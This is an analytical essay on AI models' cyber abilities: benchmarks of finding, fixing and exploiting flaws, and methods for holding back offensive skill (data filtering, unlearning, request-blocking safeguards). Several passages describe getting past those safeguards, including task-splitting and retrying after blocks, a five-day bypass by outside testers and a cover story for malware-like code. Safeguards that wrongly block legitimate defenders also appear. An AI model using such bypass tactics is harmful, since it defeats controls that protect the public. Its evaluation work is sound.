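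General ability is one possible explanation for the gap in the Firefox results. Anthropic states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with the same weights and more safeguards. But it also reports that Opus 5 equals or beats both models on many general tests. If exploit skill depended only on general ability, the Firefox results would probably be closer. Either the general tests miss a difference that matters for exploits, perhaps in model size or pretraining, or something in the Mythos models' training specifically improves exploitation. Outsiders cannot tell which from the published scores.

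Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest model in November, again as one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the company found it better at discovering vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found that its account of training did not differ meaningfully from the summaries in earlier cards. The series of rising scores therefore continues, but its cause is still unclear.

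### Other explanations for Opus 5's gains

The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to interpret than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, since Anthropic has said what it left out of Opus 5's training. It can be interpreted without knowing how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, because any training on security tasks would have raised that model's scores and made the improvement smaller. The exception is if Opus 5 started from Opus 4.8's weights, because it could then have inherited skill from that training.

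A more serious possibility is that Opus 5's improvement was measured from an artificially low starting point. Anthropic had tried to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7. If some of that reduction carried over to Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's improvement could be the return of suppressed skill. Opus 4.8's low completion rate on Firefox is consistent with this explanation, but also with an ordinary lack of skill, because the older Opus 4.6 had hardly ever finished an exploit either.

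Opus 5's pretraining may also have included patches, discussions and write-ups of some of the flaws it was tested on, which would give it an advantage in exploiting them. Its knowledge extends to May 2026, and the Firefox flaws had public fixes by early April at the latest. ExploitBench also uses known flaws, and it gives the model the patch. OSS-Fuzz has much less of this problem because its programs are fully patched. Opus 5 produced only four complete exploits there, though Opus 4.8 had produced none.

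Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument for testing Mythos Preview on undiscovered flaws, which a model cannot have memorised. The flaws it found are strong evidence of real skill. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, however, developers had patched fewer than 1 percent of those flaws, so outsiders could check only a small share of them.

Even without memorised answers, a model that was "not deliberately trained" for offensive skill may have seen a lot of security content. Anthropic does not say that it removed write-ups of old exploits from pretraining, and ordinary coding practice can include memory errors and crashes. Distillation, or training on text generated by other models, is another possible source. If some of that text came from a Mythos model fixing ordinary programs, Opus 5 could have learned useful security habits from it even though nobody chose the examples for that purpose.

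Either route would still make the skill a by-product in Anthropic's sense, but the route affects how easily a developer could avoid it. If exploit skill comes from reasoning and persistence, a developer can hardly avoid it while making a model better at programming. If much of it comes from security writing in the pretraining data, a developer could remove that writing and might lose only part of the model's usefulness. We cannot tell from the Claude results which route is responsible, because Anthropic changed the data, the training and the model's general ability together.

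## When do finding, fixing and exploiting come apart?

Claude Opus 5 looked almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but finished far fewer exploits. Such gaps can occur because finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw overlap only in part, mainly in understanding its root cause. In the FreeBSD case, that means noticing the missing length check.

### What each task adds

Finding a flaw means searching a lot of code. The FreeBSD routine is a tiny part of an operating system, and nobody tells the finder where to look. Anthropic had Claude scan nearly 6,000 C++ files in Firefox and sent the resulting 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer. A finder can miss most flaws and still be useful, as long as false alarms are rare enough for someone to check every report.

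A repair has to close every route to the flaw and leave the program's other behaviour alone. If k routes lead to the flaw, and a model closes each one with probability c, then

chance of a complete repair = cᵏ

If c is 0.8, the model repairs a flaw with one route 80 percent of the time and a flaw with five routes 33 percent of the time. The FreeBSD flaw is an easy case because it needed one length check.

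Exploits usually need a chain of steps, because operating systems and browsers have protections that limit what a single flaw can do. Firefox, for example, runs the code that displays web pages in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker must combine a sandbox escape with other exploits to take over the browser. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* lists finding flaws and exploiting them as different capabilities, and counts coping with protections as part of exploitation. If an exploit has n steps and a model completes each with probability r, then

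chance of a complete exploit = rⁿ

If an exploit takes 20 steps, a model that completes 95 percent of steps finishes 36 percent of exploits, while one that completes 99 percent finishes 82 percent. Two models with similar scores on single steps can therefore differ greatly on whole exploits.

These formulas are rough guides because they assume that steps and routes are independent, which real ones are not. They also leave out retries, which help attackers more than defenders. With five attempts, the weaker model's chance of finishing an exploit rises from 36 to 89 percent, and the attacker knows when an attempt has worked. A developer can also ask for five patches, but passing a test shows only that a patch stops the attacks included in that test.

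### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents on finding, exploiting and fixing vulnerabilities. It used 25 real open-source systems containing 40 vulnerabilities that had earned bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, of $10 to $30,485. In one of the systems, a platform for AI developers called Lunary, users could delete other people's projects because the code did not check who owned them. A successful repair added one condition to a database query.

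In the Patch task, the agent receives a description of a flaw and must fix the flaw. The patch passes if the researchers' exploit stops working and the program still passes tests of its normal behaviour. In the Exploit task, the agent also receives a description, and its exploit must work on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one. In the Detect task, the agent must produce a working exploit without a description, so this task measures finding and exploiting together.

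The table gives the share of tasks that six of the eight agents completed in up to three attempts:

| Agent software | Model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own | o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
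| Researchers' own | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Researchers' own | GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

Since Detect and Exploit both require a working exploit, the difference between them mostly reflects how hard it is to find the flaw. Running in the researchers' own software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 of the 40 flaws when it had a description and 2 without one. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a smaller hint, the CWE type to look for, the total value of the bounties they detected almost doubled, from $9,700 to $18,705.

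Zhang and colleagues also report that agents in the commercial coding tools patched far more flaws than they exploited, while agents in the researchers' own software did not. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.5 points higher on patching than on exploiting in Codex CLI, but 2.5 points lower in the researchers' software. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools' features for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. The researchers' software also limited each agent to 50 calls to the model, which may have lowered the agents' scores.

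### Why the scores do not subtract

It is tempting to treat those 42.5 points as the size of o3's defensive advantage in Codex CLI. But a score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the skill of the agent. A simple model from educational testing makes this explicit, with p as the success rate:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = skill − difficulty

For o3 in Codex CLI, the left side is 2.2 for patching and −0.1 for exploiting. The difference of 2.3 could mean that o3 is better at patching than exploiting, that the patching tasks are easier, or both. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

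The two tasks use the same 40 flaws but can still differ in difficulty, which also depends on what the agent receives and how strictly the researchers check its work. BountyBench typically tests a patch against one exploit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch can pass and still leave the flaw partly open or break something the tests do not cover. Adding more exploits and tests would probably lower the Patch scores and shrink the apparent defensive advantage, even with the same models.

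Comparing two agents on the same task is safer, because the task's difficulty cancels out. When o3 ran in Codex CLI rather than the researchers' software, its odds of patching a flaw, p/(1 − p), were about 17 times as high, but its odds of exploiting one were only 1.5 times as high. This is fairly good evidence that Codex CLI helped more with patching than with exploiting. Refusals may account for some of the difference, since o3 refused 14.1 percent of the time in Codex CLI and almost never in the researchers' software.

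### EVMbench

EVMbench applies the same three tasks to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. OpenAI released it in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 code repositories that human auditors had examined in public contests.

In the benchmark's Detect task, the agent writes a report and a language model judges how many of the known flaws appear in it, with no penalty for false alarms. In the Patch task, the agent edits the program, which must then pass its original tests and resist the benchmark's exploits. In the Exploit task, the agent attacks contracts on a private copy of a blockchain, and a program checks whether the money has moved. The best agents in the original study detected 45.6 percent of the flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset. The benchmark's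 developers concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck."

The two percentages do not support that conclusion by themselves, because the exploitable subset may simply have been easier. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reran the Detect and Exploit tasks in March with more models and agent software. Some of their results:

| Model | Detect (120 flaws) | Exploit (24 flaws) |
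|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7% | 49.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked last of 26 configurations at detection but tied for fourth of 15 at exploitation, ahead of its successor. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model's rank on one task does not predict its rank on the other.

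The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because most configurations had only one run and the Exploit task has just 24 flaws. GPT-5.2 scored from 16.7 to 37.5 percent depending on its reasoning effort setting, and it scored best at the lowest setting. If that spread is mostly chance, chance could also explain why Gemini 3 Pro beat its successor.

Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts that happened after every model they tested had been released. This removes the risk that a model remembers the answer, whereas about 36 of EVMbench's 40 repositories date from before August 2025. Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 new flaws it was graded on (65 percent), a higher rate than on EVMbench. But none of the five agents that tried to exploit the 22 flaws succeeded on any of them. The agents had six hours for each case and had to finish with a profit.

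Peng and colleagues say this directly contradicts the claim that discovery is the bottleneck. It at least shows that exploitation can be a serious obstacle in itself. The agents failed partly because they could not combine several contracts and transactions into a working attack, or gave up after repeated failures.

Search could still have contributed, because the exploiting agents received no hints. In the Detect task, a report could list a dozen suspicions and score full marks if one was right, but an attacker has to choose which to pursue. The result is also old for this field, since all the models came out by February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed it.

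### Repairs that look complete

The strongest recent evidence on repair comes from 1Password, a company that makes a password manager. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent vulnerabilities. The affected programs include Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers excluded 400 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The rest divided as follows:

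| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet selected only flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or paths through the code, which partly explains the low rate of complete repair. Most vulnerabilities are probably simpler. The average also includes results from prompts with deliberately wrong information and from three ways of working, one of which allowed the model only one attempt.

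1Password's standard was also strict, since a complete repair had to close every known route to the flaw without any erroneous change in behaviour. Some patches in the middle row rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. A looser standard, requiring only that a patch remove the flaw without adding another, would count the first two rows, which total 46.1 percent. Because the flaws and the marking both differed, the gap between BountyBench's 90 percent and 1Password's 26 percent does not mean that newer models have become worse at repair.

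More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were still fragile, because they blocked the known way of reaching the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered suspicious characters out of the input before it reached an unsafe component. A sound repair would have replaced the component with a restricted one. In an email quoted in eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet said that about 17 percent held up once the team had filtered out fragile patches. The wording is ambiguous, but this is probably a share of all the patches, since removing a third of 26 percent leaves roughly 17 percent.

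The grades are open to question because the two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each graded its own work and the other's, and the researchers averaged the grades. The critique *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) points out that, by the paper's own account, the graders missed most of the defects they were built to catch. If the graders passed many defective patches, the true rate of complete repair would be lower than 26 percent. Grading can also be too strict. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), giovannigatti corrected five tests that had rejected valid repairs, and the models' scores rose by 3 to 7 points.

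The study is good evidence that these two models struggle to fix complicated flaws, even with access to the whole codebase, which the small repair models generally lacked. It does not show how well they fix ordinary flaws on average. The news site CyberScoop also notes that the study left out newer models with stronger security skills, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From a published fix to an attack

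Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive it. Attackers can study the fix during this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack let an attacker take a file from a user's computer once the user visited a web page. Each took the model less than 48 hours to produce and cost about $1,000 in computing.

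*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, which makes them harder to spot, but that GLM 5.3 recognised which code changes mattered and chose the flaws itself. This is a kind of finding, but it is much easier than searching the whole browser, because a defender had already found the flaws and the fixes pointed to them. Any system that finds and repairs flaws faster will also produce more clues that attackers can use, unless the repairs reach users just as fast.

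Firefox's protections stopped the model from reading the file through the published flaw alone, so all the attacks on the most recent versions also used a separate, then-unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159, so attacks should be harder from that version on. Because they describe only one additional flaw, the six successes are probably not six independent demonstrations.

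The $1,000 figure also excludes preparation costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. They caution that better prompts or a stronger open model might have changed that result, and they do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

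### Conditions that join or separate the skills

Finding, fixing and exploiting improve together when the main obstacle is identifying the root cause and little work remains after that. EVMbench tested this by giving agents hints. One agent's exploitation score rose from 65.2 to 95.7 percent, and GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2 percent of the flaws when it knew which mechanism was broken. A model that became better at finding the cause unaided should therefore improve at both fixing and exploiting. These results support EVMbench's claim about discovery better than its headline scores do, but they come from contest code and may not apply to the real attacks on which every agent failed.

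A model may be able to find or exploit a flaw but fail to repair it fully when the flaw can be reached by several routes. In 1Password's experiment, wrong information about the cause or the repair cut the rate of complete repair to 15 percent, while carefully checked information raised it to only 31 percent. Even with correct information, about two thirds of the patches failed this strict standard.

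Exploitation separates from finding when protections stand between a crash and the attacker's goal. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models published fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel. The models first had to write a proof of concept that crashed the program, then turn it into an exploit:

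| Target | Model | Crashes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, 18 flaws | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Firefox engine, 18 flaws | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Windows kernel, 21 flaws | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Windows kernel, 21 flaws | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 took the same tests, so differences in difficulty cancel out. On Firefox, Mythos Preview had about 2.2 times Opus 4.8's odds of producing a crash and 6.4 times its odds of producing an exploit. The Firefox numbers are small enough for chance to play a part, but the Windows result makes chance a much less likely explanation. On Windows, Opus 4.8 caused almost as many crashes as Mythos Preview but finished no exploits. In several attempts, it had most of the parts it needed but could not combine them.

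The length of the chain seems to matter in network attacks as well. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on its hardest self-contained challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60 percent by late autumn. The same models still had trouble with long attacks in realistic environments, where they lost track of earlier results or failed to change their approach. Better agent software could narrow this gap even if the models learned nothing more about vulnerabilities.

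Developers can also deliberately combine the skills, using one to check another. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system, announced in November 2026, that finds flaws in the Linux kernel, tries to exploit them and writes patches. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator access. OpenAI says the run cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 for each flaw it confirmed and patched. Better exploitation directly improves defence here, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and shows maintainers what to repair first. Exploits are much weaker evidence that a patch is complete. If an exploit stops working, the patch has closed one route, but 1Password's results suggest that others may remain open.

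## Can developers keep defensive skill and hold back offensive skill?

Finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw all depend on understanding its cause, so a developer can't remove that understanding without harming defence. But a developer can try to hold back the skills needed later in an attack, such as getting past a browser's protections. It could filter security material out of the pretraining data, leave security tasks out of later training, or reduce those skills during or after training. These methods change what the model can do, while blocking requests limits who can use abilities the model still has.

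### Filtering the pretraining data

In filtering, a classifier checks each document before training and removes those that look like exploit write-ups or attack tools. This should be the most thorough method because the model never learns the material.

The best evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on tests of that subject and about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted later fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

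No developer seems to have published a comparable experiment on cyber skill, and there are reasons to expect a worse result. Dangerous biology is concentrated in a specialised literature, while lessons about software flaws are spread through ordinary code. VRepair, the small repair model, fixed more vulnerabilities after training only on general bug fixes than after training only on vulnerability fixes. A filter that removed everything labelled "security" would have left most of those general bug fixes, and removing them too would take away the data that helped repair most.

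Small filtering errors also add up in a large collection. Suppose 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token collection concerns attacks, and a filter removes 95 percent of that text along with 1 percent of everything else. The filter would miss about 500 million attack-related tokens, more than twice the size of PrimeVul. It would also discard about 100 billion harmless tokens, roughly ten times the number of attack-related tokens it removed. Much of the harmless text lost would probably be secure-coding guides, low-level C and other text that resembles attack material but that defenders need.

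An agent with web access could also look up much of what the filter had removed. Filtering would then mainly hold back skills that a model can't learn by reading a web page during the task. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists deduplication and classification among the filtering methods it used for recent Claude models, but does not say that it removed security material.

### Leaving out security training

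If developers leave out cyber-specific training, the model still reads about exploits in pretraining and learns to debug programs, but it doesn't practice breaking programs over thousands of rewarded attempts.

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on security tasks, yet the model finished far more exploits than its predecessor, though fewer than Mythos 5. Leaving out this training appears to have harmed ordinary programming little, since agentic coding was among the areas where Opus 5 improved most on Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's relative weakness at offence partly to the missing training, but also suggests that Mythos-class models benefit from their size. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effects of training and size without a version of Opus 5 that was trained on security tasks.

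It is also unknown how much avoiding all security tasks would weaken a model's defensive skill. A developer who did this would give up gains like those in the *CyberForge* experiment, where training on successful repair runs made the largest model clearly better at repair. Training on repair alone would keep those gains, but it would also keep working habits that could help an attacker.

### The attempt to reduce cyber skill in Claude Opus 4.7

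Anthropic tried to weaken cybersecurity skill directly in Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The company had just limited access to Mythos Preview and wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities." It did not describe those efforts, which could have involved the training data, the rewards or some form of unlearning.

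According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), the model's cyber skill was roughly the same as that of Opus 4.6, as the company had expected given the attempted reduction. The table compares the two models. The CursorBench result comes from the maker of the code editor Cursor, which Anthropic quotes in the announcement, and the others come from the system card:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
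|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (coding) | 58% | 70% |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Cybench, solved in one attempt | 100% | 96% |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Coding improved while the Cybench and CyberGym scores barely changed, as a successful differential reduction would predict. But on the Firefox test, the most clearly offensive in the table, Opus 4.7 gained partial control about twice as often as Opus 4.6. If Anthropic meant to hold back exploitation while keeping skills that defenders also use, this result suggests it didn't succeed. Full exploits were too rare to help answer the question, with two successes in 250 trials for Opus 4.6 and three for Opus 4.7.

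An external test by AISI is weak evidence of a reduction. On a simulated company network, an early version of Opus 4.7 completed fewer steps of an attack than Opus 4.6, and neither model finished it. AISI treated the result as a lower bound because more attempts or a larger budget might have changed it.

To isolate the effect of the reduction, Anthropic would need a second copy of Opus 4.7, trained in the same way but without it. The company has published no such comparison. The difference between the two released models combines several effects:

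change in score = general progress + effect of the reduction + changes to the test

On CyberGym, the net change is −1 point. The reduction lowered the score by 7 points if general progress would have added 6, about as much as the next version gained, but by only 1 point if general progress would have added nothing.

Changes to the test can reverse a comparison between two models. Anthropic first reported 67 percent on CyberGym for Opus 4.6, then raised the figure to 74 after adjusting the test software to bring out more of the model's skill. Opus 4.7 scored 6 points above the old figure but 1 point below the new one. The Firefox result for Opus 4.7 also varies. The Opus 4.7 card gives 45.2 percent for at least partial control, but the Opus 4.8 card, published the following month, gives 35.2 percent. Even the lower figure is well above the Opus 4.6 result.

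If the reduction worked and ended with Opus 4.7, cyber skill should have risen faster than general ability in the next model, Opus 4.8. On a general index that Anthropic compiles from several tests, Opus 4.8 closed a third of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It closed 57 percent of the gap on CyberGym and 65 percent on partial control in Firefox, but only 29 percent on ExploitBench and 11 percent on full Firefox exploits. These results show no clear rebound, and the effect of the reduction remains unknown.

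On OSS-Fuzz, which tests the search for unknown flaws, Anthropic found the two models roughly equal. Anthropic has published two success rates for Opus 4.8 on this test. The lower one, 38.5 percent, is probably correct, because the Opus 4.8 card reports that the model failed to score on 61.5 percent of targets. That would make the improvement in discovery from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 about 41 points rather than 18.

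### Unlearning

Researchers have published much more about unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or skill a model already has. The best-known test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2024. Its cyber part contains 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25 percent. The questions test knowledge that could help with an attack, but the model never has to carry one out.

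The same researchers introduced an unlearning method called RMU. It uses one set of texts for the model to forget, which for cyber came from GitHub, and a second set of ordinary text whose processing should stay the same. In simplified form, the loss is

loss = ‖h_new(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h_new(ordinary text) − h_old(ordinary text)‖²

Here h_new and h_old are the hidden states at one layer of the updated and original models, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the updated model's hidden states on security text towards a meaningless pattern, which leaves little for later layers to use. The second term penalises any change to the hidden states on ordinary text.

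The researchers then asked the WMDP questions again and used MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, to check for other damage:

| Model | WMDP-cyber, before | WMDP-cyber, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |

Both models lost more than 80 percent of their advantage over guessing, while their general scores fell by only one or two points. But the MMLU average obscures a loss of defensive skill. Scores on college computer science held up, but scores on introductory computer security fell sharply, and the researchers acknowledged that the method unlearned too much.

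These experiments tested coding very little. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that includes a few coding questions, fell from 7.33 to 7.10 out of 10. The small drop is somewhat reassuring, but MT-Bench can't show whether a model could still repair a large program. These older models also had little exploitation skill to lose. Removing answers to quiz questions from Zephyr is much easier than preserving a current agent's debugging ability while removing its ability to finish a Firefox exploit.

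Unlearning has also proved easy to reverse. The WMDP researchers found that later fine-tuning on the unlearned cyber text restored the model's score, and concluded that RMU did not protect open models. In 2025, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on biological knowledge and found that brief further training could undo even the best of them. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" around a skill instead of removing it.

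Some newer unlearning methods have longer-lasting effects. Bruce Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that unlearned knowledge was much harder to restore in a damaged copy of a model trained to imitate the unlearned version. The copy learns how the unlearned model behaves without inheriting all the knowledge still hidden in that model's weights. This takes a large share of the computing needed to train a model from scratch, so its computing needs are closer to those of filtering than to those of ordinary unlearning. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues still treat resistance to later tuning as an open problem for open-weight models.

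Anyone can tune an open-weight model, so a shallow reduction in offensive skill offers little protection against a determined attacker. Users of Opus 4.7 can't change its weights freely, so even a shallow reduction could limit what they get from it, unless a good prompt brings the skill back.

### Blocking requests

For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied more visibly on limits on use. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz considers these limits the important part of the release and describes them as a dry run for Mythos. The safeguards use probes of the model's hidden states to sort security requests into three groups. They block requests that almost always serve harmful purposes, such as building a computer worm, and "high-risk dual use" requests, which include writing exploits. They allow ordinary dual use, including vulnerability detection, by default.

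The safeguards block the skill but leave it in the model. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1 percent of CyberGym's flaws with the safeguards off and 7.1 percent with them on, while Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 percent and 1.0 percent. Both models scored zero on the Firefox test with the safeguards on. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a user with an exemption gets the full skill back at once, as would anyone who stole the weights and ran them without the safeguards.

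The blocks also stop work that defenders need. A maintainer often has to reproduce a reported flaw before fixing it, which is the skill CyberGym measures.

The benchmark scores also overstate the protection, because a model taking CyberGym does not try to get around the safeguards. To test them against a model that would, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker could break an offensive task into smaller steps and start again after a block. It still completed most of its tasks against the default safeguards on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but only 5 percent against the stricter safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

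Human testers had a harder time with the stricter version but still had some success. Anthropic reports that one outside team got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Adapting the method to the launch version took five days. Another company tried for about 20 hours to get help with ransomware and failed. A barrier like that would deter casual misuse, but a well-funded attacker could spend five days getting past it.

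### Source code and compiled programs

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it changed the safeguards to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and edit. The safeguards still block the same search in binaries, the compiled programs that a computer runs.

Whether a user has the source code or only the binary is a rough guide to who is asking. Someone with the source code of a commercial product usually works for the company that makes it and can fix what the model finds. People who have only the binary usually can't, and outside attackers normally look for flaws in closed software by searching its binaries. A user's stated purpose is weaker evidence, because anyone can invent one. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked for a harmless script that looked like malware, supposedly for a conference talk. Opus 4.6 hesitated because it could not verify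 the conference, while Opus 4.7 accepted the explanation and wrote the script.

But the line works poorly for open-source software. Attackers can read the code of Linux or FreeBSD as easily as the maintainers can, and they can turn published fixes into exploits. Permitting source-code searches helps both sides find flaws there, so only the block on writing exploits hinders attackers more than defenders. Many defenders also have to work with binaries, because malware almost never comes with its source code and a hospital checking a device it has bought may have only the compiled software.

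Mowshowitz objects that the rule favours companies that share only compiled programs. Outside researchers can use Opus 5 to examine an open-source product but not a closed competitor, which may have just as many flaws. The rule stops attackers from using Claude to find flaws in the closed product, but it also stops independent researchers who would have reported them. Mowshowitz also discusses Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a defender affected by such restrictions.

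### Access for vetted defenders

Both companies answer this objection by making exceptions for people they have checked. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for an exemption from blocks that interfere with legitimate work, such as vulnerability research or authorised tests of a company's defences. OpenAI's trusted-access scheme gives vetted defenders models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, that can help with security work the public versions would refuse. The limits therefore depend on who the user is as well as what they ask.

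Vetting users works better than a fixed rule for requests about binaries, because a malware analyst and a criminal may ask exactly the same question. But an attacker who steals a vetted account or a dishonest employee of an approved company also gets the permissive model.

The larger weakness is that vetting suits organisations with security departments. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may have no employer to vouch for them and may not know the scheme exists. Someone responding to an attack can't wait for an application to go through. A wrongly blocked request could delay their repairs, while a patient attacker can rephrase the request or switch to an open-weight model.

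Anthropic accepts that its safeguards sometimes block harmless work. It says it prioritized making them broad and hard to evade so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it promised to reduce mistaken blocks afterwards. In the Claude apps, the latest Opus model handles flagged requests instead, and the user sees which model answered. This helps with everyday questions more than with advanced security work, where the user wanted Fable 5 because the Opus model was weaker, and the Opus model also blocks some requests.

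Some evidence suggests that models can learn to refuse prohibited cyber requests while still helping with permitted ones. Anthropic gave its small Haiku models 61 prohibited requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6 percent of the prohibited requests and helped with 88.7 percent of the permitted ones. Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, did better on both, refusing 84.3 percent and helping with 98.9 percent. But these figures exclude the separate safeguards that screen requests, which draw most of the complaints from defenders.
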